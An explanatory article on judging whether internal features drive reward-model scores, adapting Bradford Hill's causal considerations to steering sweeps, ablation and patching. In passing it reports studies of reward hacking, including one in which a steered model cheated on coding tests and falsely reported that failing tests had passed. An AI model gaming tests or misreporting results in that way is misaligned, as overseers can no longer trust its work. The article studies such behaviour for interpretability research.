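# Judging whether a feature drives reward: dose-response criteria for steering experiments

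## Reward models, internal features and steering experiments

A reward model is a neural network that assigns a single score to a response to a prompt. Developers train it on human judgements about which of two responses is better, then use its scores in place of human judgements to train a chatbot. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It pushes the chatbot towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including things nobody meant to reward, such as padding or flattery, so it matters which properties of a text affect the score.

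Some researchers use steering experiments to test whether a feature inside a reward model drives reward. They pick an internal quantity that seems to represent a property of the text, such as wordiness, add different amounts of it while the model runs, and plot the reward against the amount added. Researchers often treat a rising curve as proof that the property causes high reward. Epidemiologists have drawn similar curves for decades to study exposures such as cigarettes and radiation, and their best-known guide to interpreting them is Austin Bradford Hill's considerations on causation.

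### From a response to a score

A reward model usually begins as an ordinary language model. Such a network splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a long list of numbers, its activation, which a stack of layers then revises. A final layer turns the last activation into a probability for every possible next token. To build a reward model, developers replace that final layer with a much smaller one that puts out one number. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the usual recipe, which takes the activation at the last token of the response and passes it through a linear head:

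r = w · h + b

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means that the network multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. In a typical reward model with eight billion parameters, h has 4,096 entries. The score comes from the last token because each position in the network draws only on the tokens up to that point, so only the last position draws on the whole response. The head could produce a score at every token, but *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out that developers following the standard recipe discard all but the last score.

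A normalisation layer just before the head rescales the activation to a standard size. In the formula, h is the rescaled activation. The layer also rescales anything an experimenter has added to the activation earlier in the model. The vector w is the reward direction, and the further a rescaled activation extends along w, the higher the reward.

The weights come from training on pairs of responses, and the rule that links scores to human choices is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the chance that item 1 beats item 2 at p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). Writing each strength as e raised to the power of a score r, and dividing top and bottom by the first strength, turns this into

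P(response 1 preferred to response 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. The difference r₁ − r₂ is the reward margin. A margin of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that people prefer response 1, and a margin of 3 to about 95%. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average of −log σ(margin), where the margin is now the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. This loss is about 0.05 for a pair the network ranks correctly by 3 points and about 3.05 for a pair it ranks incorrectly by 3 points.

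The formula uses only the margin, so adding ten points to every score would change no prediction. A reward of 4.8 is therefore meaningless without another response to compare it with, and zero has no special meaning. The units also differ between models. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) ran two open reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, on the same set of about 695 response pairs. Depending on the kind of pair, the average margin was between 4.5 and 9.4 points for Skywork and between 0.02 and 0.10 for ArmoRM. A steering effect of half a point is therefore small compared with Skywork's average margins, but at least five times as large as ArmoRM's.

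### Activations as sums of features

Layers in these networks do not overwrite the activation. Each one adds something to it:

h after the layer = h before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Attention modules carry information from one token position to another, and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) transform what is already at a position. Each module adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it as a shared channel that every module reads from and writes to. Because the reward head is linear, the reward r is also a sum, with one term for each module plus a constant, provided the normalisation's scale is held at its value for the text in question.

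Modules are too coarse a unit for studying wordiness, and a single entry of the activation often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore work with features. A feature is a direction v in activation space that they take to represent a property of the text, and its dot product with the activation, v · h, measures how strongly that property is present. This approach assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which has good support for some concepts and known counterexamples for others. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation. They also warn that a direction that steers a model towards refusing requests may capture only part of refusal, and that the model may represent refusal elsewhere too.

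Under a second hypothesis, superposition, networks store many more features than their activations have dimensions. If so, the feature directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, so adding a little of one feature slightly changes the measured values of features whose directions overlap with it.

The usual tool for finding features in bulk is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. It works in two steps. An encoder computes an activation z for every feature in the dictionary, and a decoder rebuilds the original from these:

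z = ReLU(Eh + e)

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, E and e are learned weights, each d is the direction of one feature, and c is a constant. Training makes the rebuilt ĥ resemble h while keeping most of the z's at zero. The classic version minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + … + zₘ), where λ sets how strongly feature activations are penalised. Newer versions keep the k largest values and set the rest to zero. The SAE in *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2025) has 16,384 features, of which 64 can be active at once. If the SAE operates on the final activation, a feature with activation z and direction d contributes z(w · d) to the reward the head computes.

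An SAE's features are numbered but not labeled. A person or, often now, a language model reads the passages where a feature such as 1472 is most active and writes a description. In the safety study, GPT-4o's ratings of how far a feature had to do with safety matched human ratings exactly for over 80% of 500 sampled features. That is decent agreement, but it concerns the texts on which a feature is active, not how the reward model uses the feature. A "verbosity feature" is a direction with a label based on such texts. The SAE's reconstruction of an activation also always misses part of the original.

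### Steering, ablation and patching

To find out what a feature does, the experimenter has to change it. Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations during a forward pass, which is a single run of the network on a text:

h → h + αv

For an SAE feature, v is the decoder direction d, as in *Look Before You Steer* (2026). *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) describes the main alternative, which needs no SAE. The experimenter averages the activations on texts with the property and on texts without it, and uses the difference between the two averages as v. The number α becomes a dose once it has stated units, such as standard deviations of the feature's activation on ordinary text. A dose-response curve plots the outcome against the dose, with everything else held fixed. In such an experiment on a reward model, the text stays the same, and the later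 layers continue from an activation that the text did not produce.

Ablation removes the feature's own activation:

h → h − (a − a₀)v

Here a is the feature's current activation, which is z for an SAE feature and v · h for a plain direction v of length one. The experimenter replaces a with a₀, which is either zero or the feature's average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, slightly favour averages when replacing whole activations, because zero has no special meaning there. For an SAE feature, however, zero means that the feature is inactive.

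Activation patching copies an activation from one text's run into another's:

h(text B) → h(text A)

Heimersheim and Nanda explain activation patching with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, copying activations from the second run into the first, one location at a time, shows where the network stores the landmark. Copying activations from the altered text into the original run tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. The two tests can give different results. Suppose a reward model raises the score for a citation only when the response is also on topic. Corrupting either signal removes the increase, so both look necessary, but when both are corrupted, restoring only one does not bring the increase back.

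Reward models suit this method because a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt form a natural pair. Nadaf used such pairs to compare each module's contribution to the reward, calculated with the sum described earlier, with the change in reward when patching disturbs that module. On one pair about helpfulness, the last MLP in Skywork made the largest contribution, 5.60 points, but patching the first MLP changed the reward most, by 30.31 points. Over three pairs, the rank correlation between the two measures averaged −0.256 in Skywork and −0.027 in ArmoRM. Three pairs per model are far too few to trust those values. But the gap has general causes: later layers compute with what earlier layers wrote, and parallel routes can make up for a module that drops out. A feature's direct contribution to the score is therefore poor evidence of how the score would change if the feature did.

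### Two meanings of "reward feature"

The phrase "reward feature" usually refers to a feature inside a reward model that researchers think affects its score. It can also refer to a feature inside a trained model that researchers claim changes how much reward the model earns, or whether it earns that reward honestly.

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) provide a recent case of this second kind in *Breaking Bad*. They extracted a "task badness" direction in the language model Qwen3.6-27B from stories about everyday tasks going well or badly. They then steered the model while it worked on coding problems with contradictory tests, which it could pass only by cheating. On one problem the unsteered model cheated in 97% of runs. Subtracting the direction at doses of 0.125, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5 of the activation's usual length lowered the rate to 83%, 39%, 10% and 0%. The last result is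 suspect because at that dose, in 13 of 20 runs, the model repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed.

Other work does not intervene on the features it studies. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compares SAE features on 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward pieces of reasoning. The high-reward pieces were also longer, so a feature that separates the two groups may track only length.

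### Features found in reward models

In 2024 a small interpretability project trained six SAEs on a reward model of about seven billion parameters, which the researchers called a preference model, an older term. The model had been trained on Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. The SAEs were fitted at layers between 2 and 20 and had about 32,000 features each. Testing every feature separately would have been slow, so the researchers estimated all the effects at once, using a gradient-based approximation to patching on the 2,000 comparisons with the largest gaps in reward. They then ablated the 300 features with the strongest estimated effects, one at a time, to measure the real change.

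Some of the effects were large. One feature was active on the word "know" after "I don't", and ablating it raised the reward of one preferred response from 4.79 to 6.02. The score of the rejected response, on which the feature was inactive, did not change. Features for web addresses and repeated text also lowered the reward, while features for thanks and for conceding that the user was right raised it. The researchers then wrote these properties into responses by hand, and adding a polite exchange of thanks to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score. The penalty on web addresses seems to come from the training data, in which one reader counted 940 pairs where "https://" appeared only in the rejected response and 199 where it appeared only in the preferred one.

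In this project, ablating the relevant features usually closed only part of the reward gap between two responses. Features for film titles and famous names had looked important on the dataset, but the researchers could not use them to raise a score by editing text. All the hand-written examples were short. The study also removed features and rewrote responses but never increased a feature's strength in steps, so it produced no dose-response curves.

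Later work has tried to use such features. Shi and colleagues use safety features to choose which training comparisons to relabel or discard. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of SAE features. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, switch off formatting features in finished reward models, and *IR³* (2026) breaks a reward down by feature to detect reward hacking, which means earning high scores by unintended means.

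### A rising curve for verbosity

Reward models are often said to favour long answers, so verbosity is a natural feature to test. Nadaf derived a verbosity direction from contrasting texts and added it to Skywork's residual stream at six values of α between −2 and 2. The reward rose almost linearly, by 0.911 points per unit of α, or roughly 18% of Skywork's average margin on the verbosity pairs. In ArmoRM, the same procedure gave a slope of −0.0032, a decrease per unit of α equal to about 6% of that model's average margin.

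Skywork's reward rises as the "verbosity" feature is turned up, but when Nadaf also showed it short and long versions of an answer, the long versions scored lower. There were only three such pairs, and they may well be unrepresentative. These results leave open why the reward model gives high scores. Perhaps Skywork does reward wordiness and the three pairs are misleading. The direction might instead represent something that tends to accompany wordy answers, such as thoroughness, or the added vector might raise the score for reasons unrelated to verbosity.

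## What Hill's considerations say about dose-response

In the verbosity curve, two things rise together, and several explanations fit. Epidemiologists faced this problem long before reward models existed. The medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill discussed it in *The Environment and Disease* (1965), a lecture at the first meeting of the Royal Society of Medicine's section for occupational medicine. He took the case of a respiratory illness that is more common where the air contains a certain dust, and asked when a researcher may conclude that the dust causes the illness. He declined to define causation. For prevention, he wanted to know whether changing the amount of dust would change how often the illness occurred.

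Höfler (2005), in *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality*, reads this as a counterfactual idea of cause. On that view, the effect of an exposure on a person is the difference between that person's outcomes with and without it. Steering experiments address the same kind of question, with a feature in place of the dust and the reward in place of the illness.

### The nine considerations

Hill assumed that researchers had already found a clear association, too large to explain by chance. He then listed nine things to examine before deciding that causation is the most likely explanation.

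Hill put strength of association first. In the early twentieth century, chimney sweeps died of scrotal cancer at about 200 times the rate of workers with no special exposure to tar or mineral oils. Cigarette smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers. They died of coronary thrombosis at most at twice the rate of non-smokers, which makes it easier to suspect that the cause is something else associated with smoking, such as diet or lack of exercise.

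Consistency means that different researchers find the association in different places and by different methods. A US government committee had found the link between smoking and lung cancer in 29 studies that looked back at patients' histories and 7 that followed people forward. Hill gave much less weight to exact repetition, because it can reproduce the original study's mistake. Suppose researchers ask ulcer patients and hernia patients in hospital about recent crises at home. A man whose wife has just left him still has to go to hospital with a perforated ulcer, but he can put off a hernia operation. The ulcer patients would therefore report more crises even if crises didn't cause ulcers, and repeating the study would not remove this bias.

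An association is specific when it is limited to particular people and particular outcomes. Between 1929 and 1938, among about a thousand workers and pensioners of a nickel refinery in South Wales, 16 died of lung cancer and 11 of nasal cancer. National death rates predicted about one lung cancer death and a fraction of a nasal cancer death. Causes other than cancer killed 67, against an expected 72. Hill thought this was strong evidence of an industrial hazard. But he warned against demanding specificity, because infected milk spreads diseases as different as scarlet fever and typhoid.

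Temporality requires that the cause come before the effect. A diet might lead to a disease, or the early stages of the disease might change what people eat. The next consideration is the biological gradient, Hill's name for a dose-response curve. Plausibility follows, and it depends on the biological knowledge of the day. For example, one nineteenth-century essayist thought it ridiculous to blame typhus on vermin. Coherence means that a causal reading does not seriously conflict with what is already known about the disease. Experiment means reducing or removing the suspected cause, such as dust in a workshop, and seeing whether the illness declines. The last consideration is analogy. After thalidomide and rubella, doctors would accept slighter evidence against another drug or virus in pregnancy.

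Hill's example of a gradient came from a study of British doctors. Lung cancer killed 0.07 per 1,000 non-smokers a year, 0.57 of those who smoked 1–14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 of those who smoked 15–24, and 2.27 of those who smoked 25 or more. If we use the middle of each band, the death rate rises by about 0.07 per 1,000 for each additional daily cigarette. Hill thought this nearly straight line added "a very great deal" to the fact that smokers die more often. The causal case would have been weaker, though still possible, if light smokers had died at a higher rate than heavy smokers, because it would have needed a more complicated explanation.

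Hill held that none of his nine considerations could settle whether an association was causal, and that none was indispensable. He meant them to help people decide whether any other explanation was as likely as cause and effect. Teachers of epidemiology have nevertheless often presented them as a checklist, and *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* points out that the checklist comes with no method for deciding whether each item is met or for combining the results.

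### Gradients in observational data

A gradient helps because a rival explanation has to account for the size of the effect at each amount, as well as for the difference between exposed and unexposed groups. Suppose that smoking were harmless and that some hidden yes-or-no trait caused the additional deaths. The ratio of a group's death rate to the non-smokers' rate could then be no larger than the ratio of the trait's frequency in that group to its frequency among non-smokers. The trait would have to be at least 8 times as common among the lightest smokers as among non-smokers, at least 20 times as common in the middle group and at least 32 times as common among the heaviest smokers. Hill argued that anything so closely tied to the amount people smoked should be easy to detect. *E-Synthesis*, a framework for assessing drug side effects, gives a more general reason for ranking a gradient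 above a bare association, which is that a gradient requires a clear pattern over at least three points.

The pattern of doses is most useful when rival theories imply different patterns. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, describe a dispute over oestrogen therapy and cancer of the womb lining. Women who took oestrogen had a much higher recorded risk. Sceptics suggested that oestrogen caused bleeding, which sent women to a doctor, who then found cancers that would otherwise have gone unnoticed for longer. If oestrogen caused the cancers, risk should tend to rise with the dose and length of use. If the sceptics were right, risk should be highest in women who had just started and lower in long-term users, because the bleeding tends to begin early. Researchers found the same association in both groups, which ruled out the sceptics' theory for all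 but a small fraction of cases, although it also didn't match the rising curve that the causal theory implied.

Confounding is the usual way for a gradient to mislead. A confounder is a common cause of the exposure and the outcome, and it can produce a smooth curve where the exposure does nothing. Miao (2025), in *Leveraging specificity for causal inference in observational studies*, sets out a linear model of confounding, which for one exposure and one confounder comes to

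observed slope = β + δγ

Here β is the real effect of one more unit of exposure, δ is the average rise in the confounder per unit of exposure, and γ is the confounder's own effect on the outcome. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of alcohol and tuberculosis, with overcrowded housing as a cause of both. Suppose that each additional daily drink goes with 0.2 more people per room (δ), and that each additional person per room adds 5 cases of tuberculosis per 100,000 (γ). Even if alcohol has no effect, the dose-response relationship will then be a straight line, with each additional daily drink appearing to add one case per 100,000.

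A real cause can also fail to produce a steady gradient. Shimonovich and colleagues mention allergens, which may have no effect below a threshold. Höfler cites an argument that a J-shaped curve might be only partly causal, with exposure producing one part and confounding another.

Epidemiologists disagree about how strongly a gradient supports a causal claim. GRADE, the most widely used system for rating medical evidence, raises its rating of non-randomised studies when they show one, on the grounds that confounding is then less likely. Shimonovich and colleagues think gradients count for less than people commonly assume, because confounding produces them so easily. Weiss (1981) had already given this warning in *Inferring Causal Relationships*. The statistician Paul Rosenbaum took a middle position in 2003. He asked how strong a hidden bias would have to be to explain a result away, and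 found that a gradient sometimes increases the required strength and sometimes does not. A study without a gradient can even withstand more hidden bias than a study with one. Rosenbaum (2004), in *Design sensitivity in observational studies*, proposed a measure of how much gradients and other design features help to separate causes from hidden biases.

Rosenbaum's position seems the most defensible, because it makes the value of a dose-response gradient depend on the particular rival explanations and data. It also fits Höfler's version of the consideration, which accepts any shape that a theory of the subject predicts, even one that is neither straight nor steadily rising.

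### When the experimenter sets the dose

If we plotted the reward of many ordinary texts against the natural activation of a verbosity feature, the curve would be observational and open to every objection above. Thoroughness would be an obvious confounder. In a steering experiment, the researcher chooses the dose and gives the model the same texts at every dose. The thoroughness of the texts therefore cannot rise with the dose, which makes δ zero and removes the confounding term.

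A steering experiment has one advantage over a clinical trial because a reward model can score the same text at every dose. The researcher therefore sees each text's reward both with and without the vector. A trial has to compare two groups, since no patient can both take a drug and not take it, and in a small trial the groups may differ by chance. Nadaf's sweep therefore establishes that adding the verbosity vector raised Skywork's reward on the texts in the experiment.

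This is a claim about the vector. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use refusal as an example. If researchers change a model's activations and it refuses more often, they may conclude that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found the mechanism of refusal or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt.

A rising curve is also much easier to obtain in a network than in a population. Hill's smokers could easily have shown no gradient, or a falling one. In a network, a small dose of any direction usually changes the reward roughly in proportion to the dose, and if the reward falls, the researcher can reverse the direction to make it rise. At the reward head the proportionality is exact, because adding αv to the rescaled activation changes the reward by α(w · v). The slope is zero only if v is at right angles to the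 reward direction, which a random direction almost never is.

### Compound treatments

Controlling the dose does not settle what the dose consists of. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, discuss surgery that any of three surgeons might perform. They write Y(a, k) for a patient's outcome under treatment a in version k, so that Y(1, 1), Y(1, 2) and Y(1, 3) are the outcomes of surgery by each surgeon. "The effect of surgery" on this patient is a single number only if the version makes no difference:

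Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′) for all versions k and k′

If the condition fails, a randomised trial still estimates an average effect, but the average depends on which surgeons operated. In general, according to *Extending the sufficient component cause model*, researchers have defined several treatments as one, and each may affect the same person differently. The condition can also hold for one outcome and fail for another. For example, the choice of surgeon might alter survival but not the length of the hospital stay.

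A researcher can increase verbosity by steering the activations or by writing a longer answer. Steering can use an SAE feature's decoder direction or a difference between average activations, added at an early or a late layer. In Skywork, steering and lengthening the answers moved the reward in opposite directions, though this may be due to chance because Nadaf's sample was tiny. If the difference is real, verbosity has no single effect on Skywork's reward, and any claim about its effect has to specify how verbosity was increased.

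A single version can also change several things at once, which makes it a compound treatment. Miao notes that tobacco smoke, for example, contains over 7,000 chemicals, including some nitrosamines that are strongly implicated in lung cancer and 4-aminobiphenyl, which may contribute to bladder cancer. A trial that assigned people to smoke different amounts would remove confounding and show whether smoke causes cancer. It could not identify the chemical responsible, because doubling the number of cigarettes roughly doubles a person's intake of every chemical in them.

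Steering vectors have the same defect. Suppose the vector v is a mixture of a wordiness direction u₁ and a thoroughness direction u₂:

v = c₁u₁ + c₂u₂

If the reward responds roughly linearly, adding αv changes it by about α(c₁β₁ + c₂β₂), where β₁ and β₂ are the effects of the two components. The experimenter sees only the sum. If c₁ is 0.8, c₂ is 0.6, β₁ is zero and β₂ is 1.5, the slope is 0.9, about what Nadaf measured in Skywork, even though wordiness contributes nothing. Testing more doses would add points along the same line without separating the components. Real vectors may have many components, including features that overlap with the intended one and the disturbance from pushing an activation to values that ordinary text never produces.

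VanderWeele and Hernan suggest that researchers facing multiple versions of a treatment either narrow the claim to one version, such as surgery by surgeon 2, or estimate an average over a stated mix of versions. For steering, the narrow claim would be that this vector, added at this layer, raises the reward. A sweep often supports only that claim, which may be enough for someone who only wants to control the score. A claim about the property in the feature's label needs evidence that separates the effects of the intervention's ingredients.

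### The nine considerations as steering tests

The table gives a steering test for each consideration and compares the consideration's weight in steering experiments with its weight in observational research. A matched control direction has the same size as the tested direction but lacks the property in question.

| Consideration | Steering test | Weight in steering |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Compare the change in reward with the model's usual margins and with the change under matched control directions | About the same, once controls set the scale |
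| Consistency | Repeat with other prompts, other reward models and other ways of deriving the direction | About the same; a new method is worth more than a rerun |
| Specificity | Name outcomes that should not change, and check them; check that control directions leave the reward alone | Gains |
| Temporality | None needed, since the vector enters before the network computes the reward | Loses |
| Biological gradient | Run several doses and compare the curve with a shape predicted beforehand | A plain rise loses; a predicted shape keeps some value |
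| Plausibility | Look for a route from the feature to the reward head, and for a reason in the training data | Modest |
| Coherence | Compare the result with ablation, edited texts and the feature's behaviour on ordinary text | Gains |
| Experiment | The sweep itself, and removal of the feature | Decisive for the vector, less so for the property |
| Analogy | Look for similar effects of similar features in other models | Barely transfers |

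Every steering experiment satisfies temporality, which Höfler calls the only indispensable condition for a causal effect in an individual, so temporality cannot help anyone choose between candidate features. A rise in reward alone also helps little, because almost any direction can produce one.

Specificity has had a poor reputation in epidemiology. Höfler cites Rothman and Greenland's verdict that demanding it is "useless and misleading", since one cause can have many effects, but he also gives an example where it works. Helmets should prevent only head injuries, so if cyclists with helmets also break fewer legs, they are probably more careful riders. Shimonovich and colleagues recommend this kind of check, using what they call falsification outcomes. For example, a study of whether drinking causes tuberculosis could also look at head lice, which overcrowding might cause but drinking does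 not. If drinkers still have more lice after researchers adjust for overcrowding, the adjustment has probably failed, and the link between drinking and tuberculosis is suspect too.

Epidemiologists struggle to find such outcomes because so many things in a population are connected. People who run steering experiments can construct them, for example by writing two answers of equal length that differ only in accuracy and checking that a verbosity vector leaves the margin between them unchanged. They can also make as many control directions as they like. These tests address compound treatment directly, which makes specificity much more useful here than in epidemiology. Its value still depends on knowing which outcomes should stay fixed, and Höfler thinks the consideration is useful only when the causal system is simple and researchers largely understand it. Reward models are not simple, and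 a verbosity feature might properly affect several outcomes, much as milk could carry several diseases. A researcher therefore has to name the outcomes before running the sweep, and an unexpected change in one of them may show that the theory was wrong about the outcome but right about the feature.

Coherence is more useful for studying reward models than in epidemiology, where Shimonovich and colleagues found little use for it, partly because it is hard to tell apart from plausibility. With a reward model, a researcher can check coherence within days by comparing the effects of steering, removing the feature and editing the text. This comparison matters more than it would in a drug trial because steering produces activations that no text produced, and agreement with ordinary text is the main reason to think the result applies outside the experiment.

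Analogy is the weakest of Hill's nine considerations, and Shimonovich and colleagues doubt its value even in epidemiology. Doctors who compared a new drug with thalidomide could rely on human pregnancies being similar. But two reward models may differ in their training data and internal directions, and Nadaf's verbosity slopes for Skywork and ArmoRM had different signs.

### Whether experiments make the list redundant

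A serious objection to using Hill's list here is that he was speaking to people who could seldom experiment. He put experiment eighth, as something available only occasionally, and said that it might provide the strongest support. Researchers who can set the dose already have that support, and most of the other considerations are indirect ways of guarding against confounders that steering has removed. Rothman and Greenland go further and reject criteria for causation altogether. They think epidemiologists should measure the size of an effect instead of using criteria to decide whether there is one. On this view, a steering study should report the change in reward with its uncertainty, report the same figures for control directions, and omit the nine considerations. The list could also become a checklist again, with researchers easily ticking off temporality, gradient and experiment.

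The objection is correct about the vector, because once a researcher has measured what adding it does, Hill's list contributes nothing to that finding. But researchers who make claims about reward features go further and say that the model rewards a property such as wordiness or politeness. They infer that property from the vector, and there are other plausible explanations, so Hill's underlying question of whether another explanation is equally likely still applies. Rothman and Greenland themselves warn that experimental control does not guarantee against error. Their oestrogen case shows the better way to use a gradient, which is to work out what curve each explanation implies and then look for the doses at which the curves differ.

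The list is also modestly useful as a reminder of evidence that a sweep leaves out, such as specificity and coherence, which are easy to neglect when the curve looks good. How much evidence a researcher needs depends on the decision. Hill would have restricted a drug for morning sickness on slight evidence, but he wanted very strong evidence before making people give up a fuel or a food they liked. Similarly, marking a feature for closer inspection does little harm if the suspicion turns out to be wrong, but switching it off in a reward model that is training a chatbot could do real damage.

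Statistical significance cannot replace these considerations. Hill said that significance tests show what effects chance can produce and "contribute nothing" beyond that to the proof of a hypothesis. Researchers can make the error on almost any slope very small by running the reward model on enough texts. Measuring Nadaf's verbosity slope on 100,000 responses would make the estimate more precise, but it would not show whether the model rewards length or thoroughness.

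## Setting up the sweep: claim, dose, outcome and controls

A researcher who reports that a feature drives reward may be making any of three claims. A dose sweep directly tests only one of them, the injection claim.

| Claim | Quantity to estimate | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Injection: adding the feature changes the reward | r(x; h + αv) − r(x; h) | Steering |
| Contribution: the feature's own activation affects the reward | r(x; h) − r(x; h − (a − a₀)v) | Ablation, on texts where the feature is active |
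| Property: more of the property in the text changes the reward | r(x′) − r(x) | Rewriting the text |

Here r(x; h) is the reward for text x when the chosen layer has activation h, and x′ is a version of x with more of the property and as little else changed as possible. The researcher averages each quantity over many texts. Joshi and colleagues call such a quantity an estimand and want researchers to name it and the kind of intervention they will use before interpreting any result.

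An injection claim can be true when the contribution claim is false. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a small network to store artificial features in fewer dimensions than there were features, then trained SAEs on its activations. The network stored some pairs of features as opposite ends of a single direction. The SAE learned one feature for each such direction, and its encoder, which discards negative values, made that feature active at only one end. Ablating the SAE feature had no effect on the artificial feature at the other end, because the SAE feature was already inactive there. Yet pushing the SAE feature in the negative direction switched that artificial feature on, and moved it 143 to 310 times as much as it moved the others on average. A contribution claim can also be true when the injection claim is false, for example when a feature's effect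 has already reached its maximum and adding more does nothing.

Adding a feature's direction can also affect the reward differently from adding the property itself to the text. Of six directions that Nadaf added to Skywork, "agreement" raised the reward fastest, by 1.002 points per unit, but Skywork scored sycophantic versions of answers lower than plain ones. Nadaf had only two such pairs, and agreement is not quite the same as sycophancy, so this result is a reason for caution but doesn't refute the claim that agreement drives reward.

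A reward model can also represent a property without using it. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, give the example of a reward model that detects agreement with the user but does not score a response higher because of it. A well-labelled feature that is active on responses that agree with the user therefore does not support any of the three claims by itself.

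Before running a sweep, it helps to write out the injection claim in full. For verbosity, it might be "Adding the verbosity direction to every response token at layer 16 of Skywork, at doses of up to two standard deviations, raises the reward of ordinary answers by more than matched control directions do." This sentence specifies the layer, the token positions, the unit of dose, the outcome and the comparison, each of which can change the result.

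### Units of dose

Nadaf's doses were raw coefficients, the number α that multiplies v. The effect of a given α depends on the length of v and on the size of the activations at the layer. The residual stream usually grows as successive modules add to it. The table shows what α = 8 amounts to at two layers, using a v of length one and invented but plausible activations.

| | Early layer | Late layer |
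|---|---|---|
| Average length of the activation | 10 | 200 |
| Standard deviation of the feature | 0.5 | 8 |
| Largest natural value above the feature's average | 2 | 32 |
| **α = 8 as a share of activation length** | 80% | 4% |
| **α = 8 in standard deviations** | 16 | 1 |
| **α = 8 as a multiple of the largest natural value** | 4 | 0.25 |

A dose of α = 8 would overwhelm the activation at the early layer but fall within its ordinary fluctuation at the late layer. A researcher who used this dose at both layers could easily conclude that the early layer matters more.

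Real experiments need a similarly wide range of coefficients. *RAPTOR* (2026) adjusts α separately for each layer and prompt until a probe, a small classifier that detects a concept in the activations, gives a chosen extreme reading. The median α was between about 3.6 and 12.4, depending on the task, but the largest was 249. Some of the spread is because prompts start at different distances from the target. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) joined the vectors from all layers into one. The late layers dominated when it kept the raw units, so it also tried versions that scaled each layer's part in standard deviations.

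Many researchers express the dose as a share of the activation's length. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, steered three language models with over a thousand concept directions, using

h → h + α n̄ v

where v has length one and n̄ is the average length of the activation at that layer on unsteered answers. They used α = 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 in both directions. This makes layers roughly comparable, but not features. If one feature at the late layer has a standard deviation of 8 and another has a standard deviation of 1, a dose of 10% is 20 raw units for both. That is 2.5 standard deviations of the first feature and 20 of the second.

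Standard deviations of the feature's natural activation avoid this and suit directions that researchers compute from average activations. They work badly for SAE features, which are inactive on most text. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on 1% of tokens and zero on the rest. Its standard deviation is about 1, so a dose of ten standard deviations only brings the feature to its usual active level. A percentile of the activations above zero works better for these features. The largest natural activation is a common alternative, but it depends on a single token and tends to increase with the amount of text the researcher searches.

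None of these units takes account of whether the feature has moved without the features that normally accompany it. The Mahalanobis length does:

D = √(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ)

Here δ is the added vector αv, and Σ is the covariance matrix of natural activations, which records how the entries vary individually and together. Suppose verbosity and thoroughness lie along separate axes, each with a standard deviation of 1, and have a correlation of 0.95. Adding one standard deviation of verbosity alone gives D = 1/√(1 − 0.95²), or about 3.2. D is large because high verbosity rarely occurs with unchanged thoroughness, even though the verbosity value itself is ordinary. Nadaf's software includes this kind of check for patched activations and estimates the covariance from preference data. Estimating Σ takes a lot of text because an activation with 4,096 entries has more than eight million variances and covariances.

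Standard deviations or percentiles seem the best main unit for dose. The share of activation length and the Mahalanobis length belong beside them in the report, as does the raw coefficient, so that others can repeat the experiment.

### Staying inside the natural range

Even a small dose can take a feature outside its natural range if the text already has a high value. Adding two standard deviations to a response that is two above average puts it at four above. A researcher therefore needs to record both the amount added and the level each text reaches.

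Another option is to set the level directly. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, do this with a cap and a floor. With p = v · h as the feature's current value and τ as a threshold, these are

cap: h → h − max(0, p − τ)v

floor: h → h + max(0, τ − p)v

The cap lowers any value above τ to τ, the floor raises any value below τ to τ, and both leave other activations unchanged. To stop a language model from cheating on coding tasks, Meek and colleagues chose thresholds by looking at the feature's natural values on cheating and other reasoning. In a reward model, a researcher could sweep τ through the natural range. The feature would then take only values that it takes on ordinary text, although its combination with other features might still be unusual. A cap is also relevant to the contribution claim because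 it removes part of the feature's own activation.

For an ordinary additive sweep, a reasonable set of doses is −3, −2, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 standard deviations. Most of these keep a typical text within the natural range, and the outer ones show whether the response changes beyond it. The zero dose should go through the same code as the others, because it should reproduce the unsteered reward exactly, and a mismatch often means there is a bug.

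### Layer and token position

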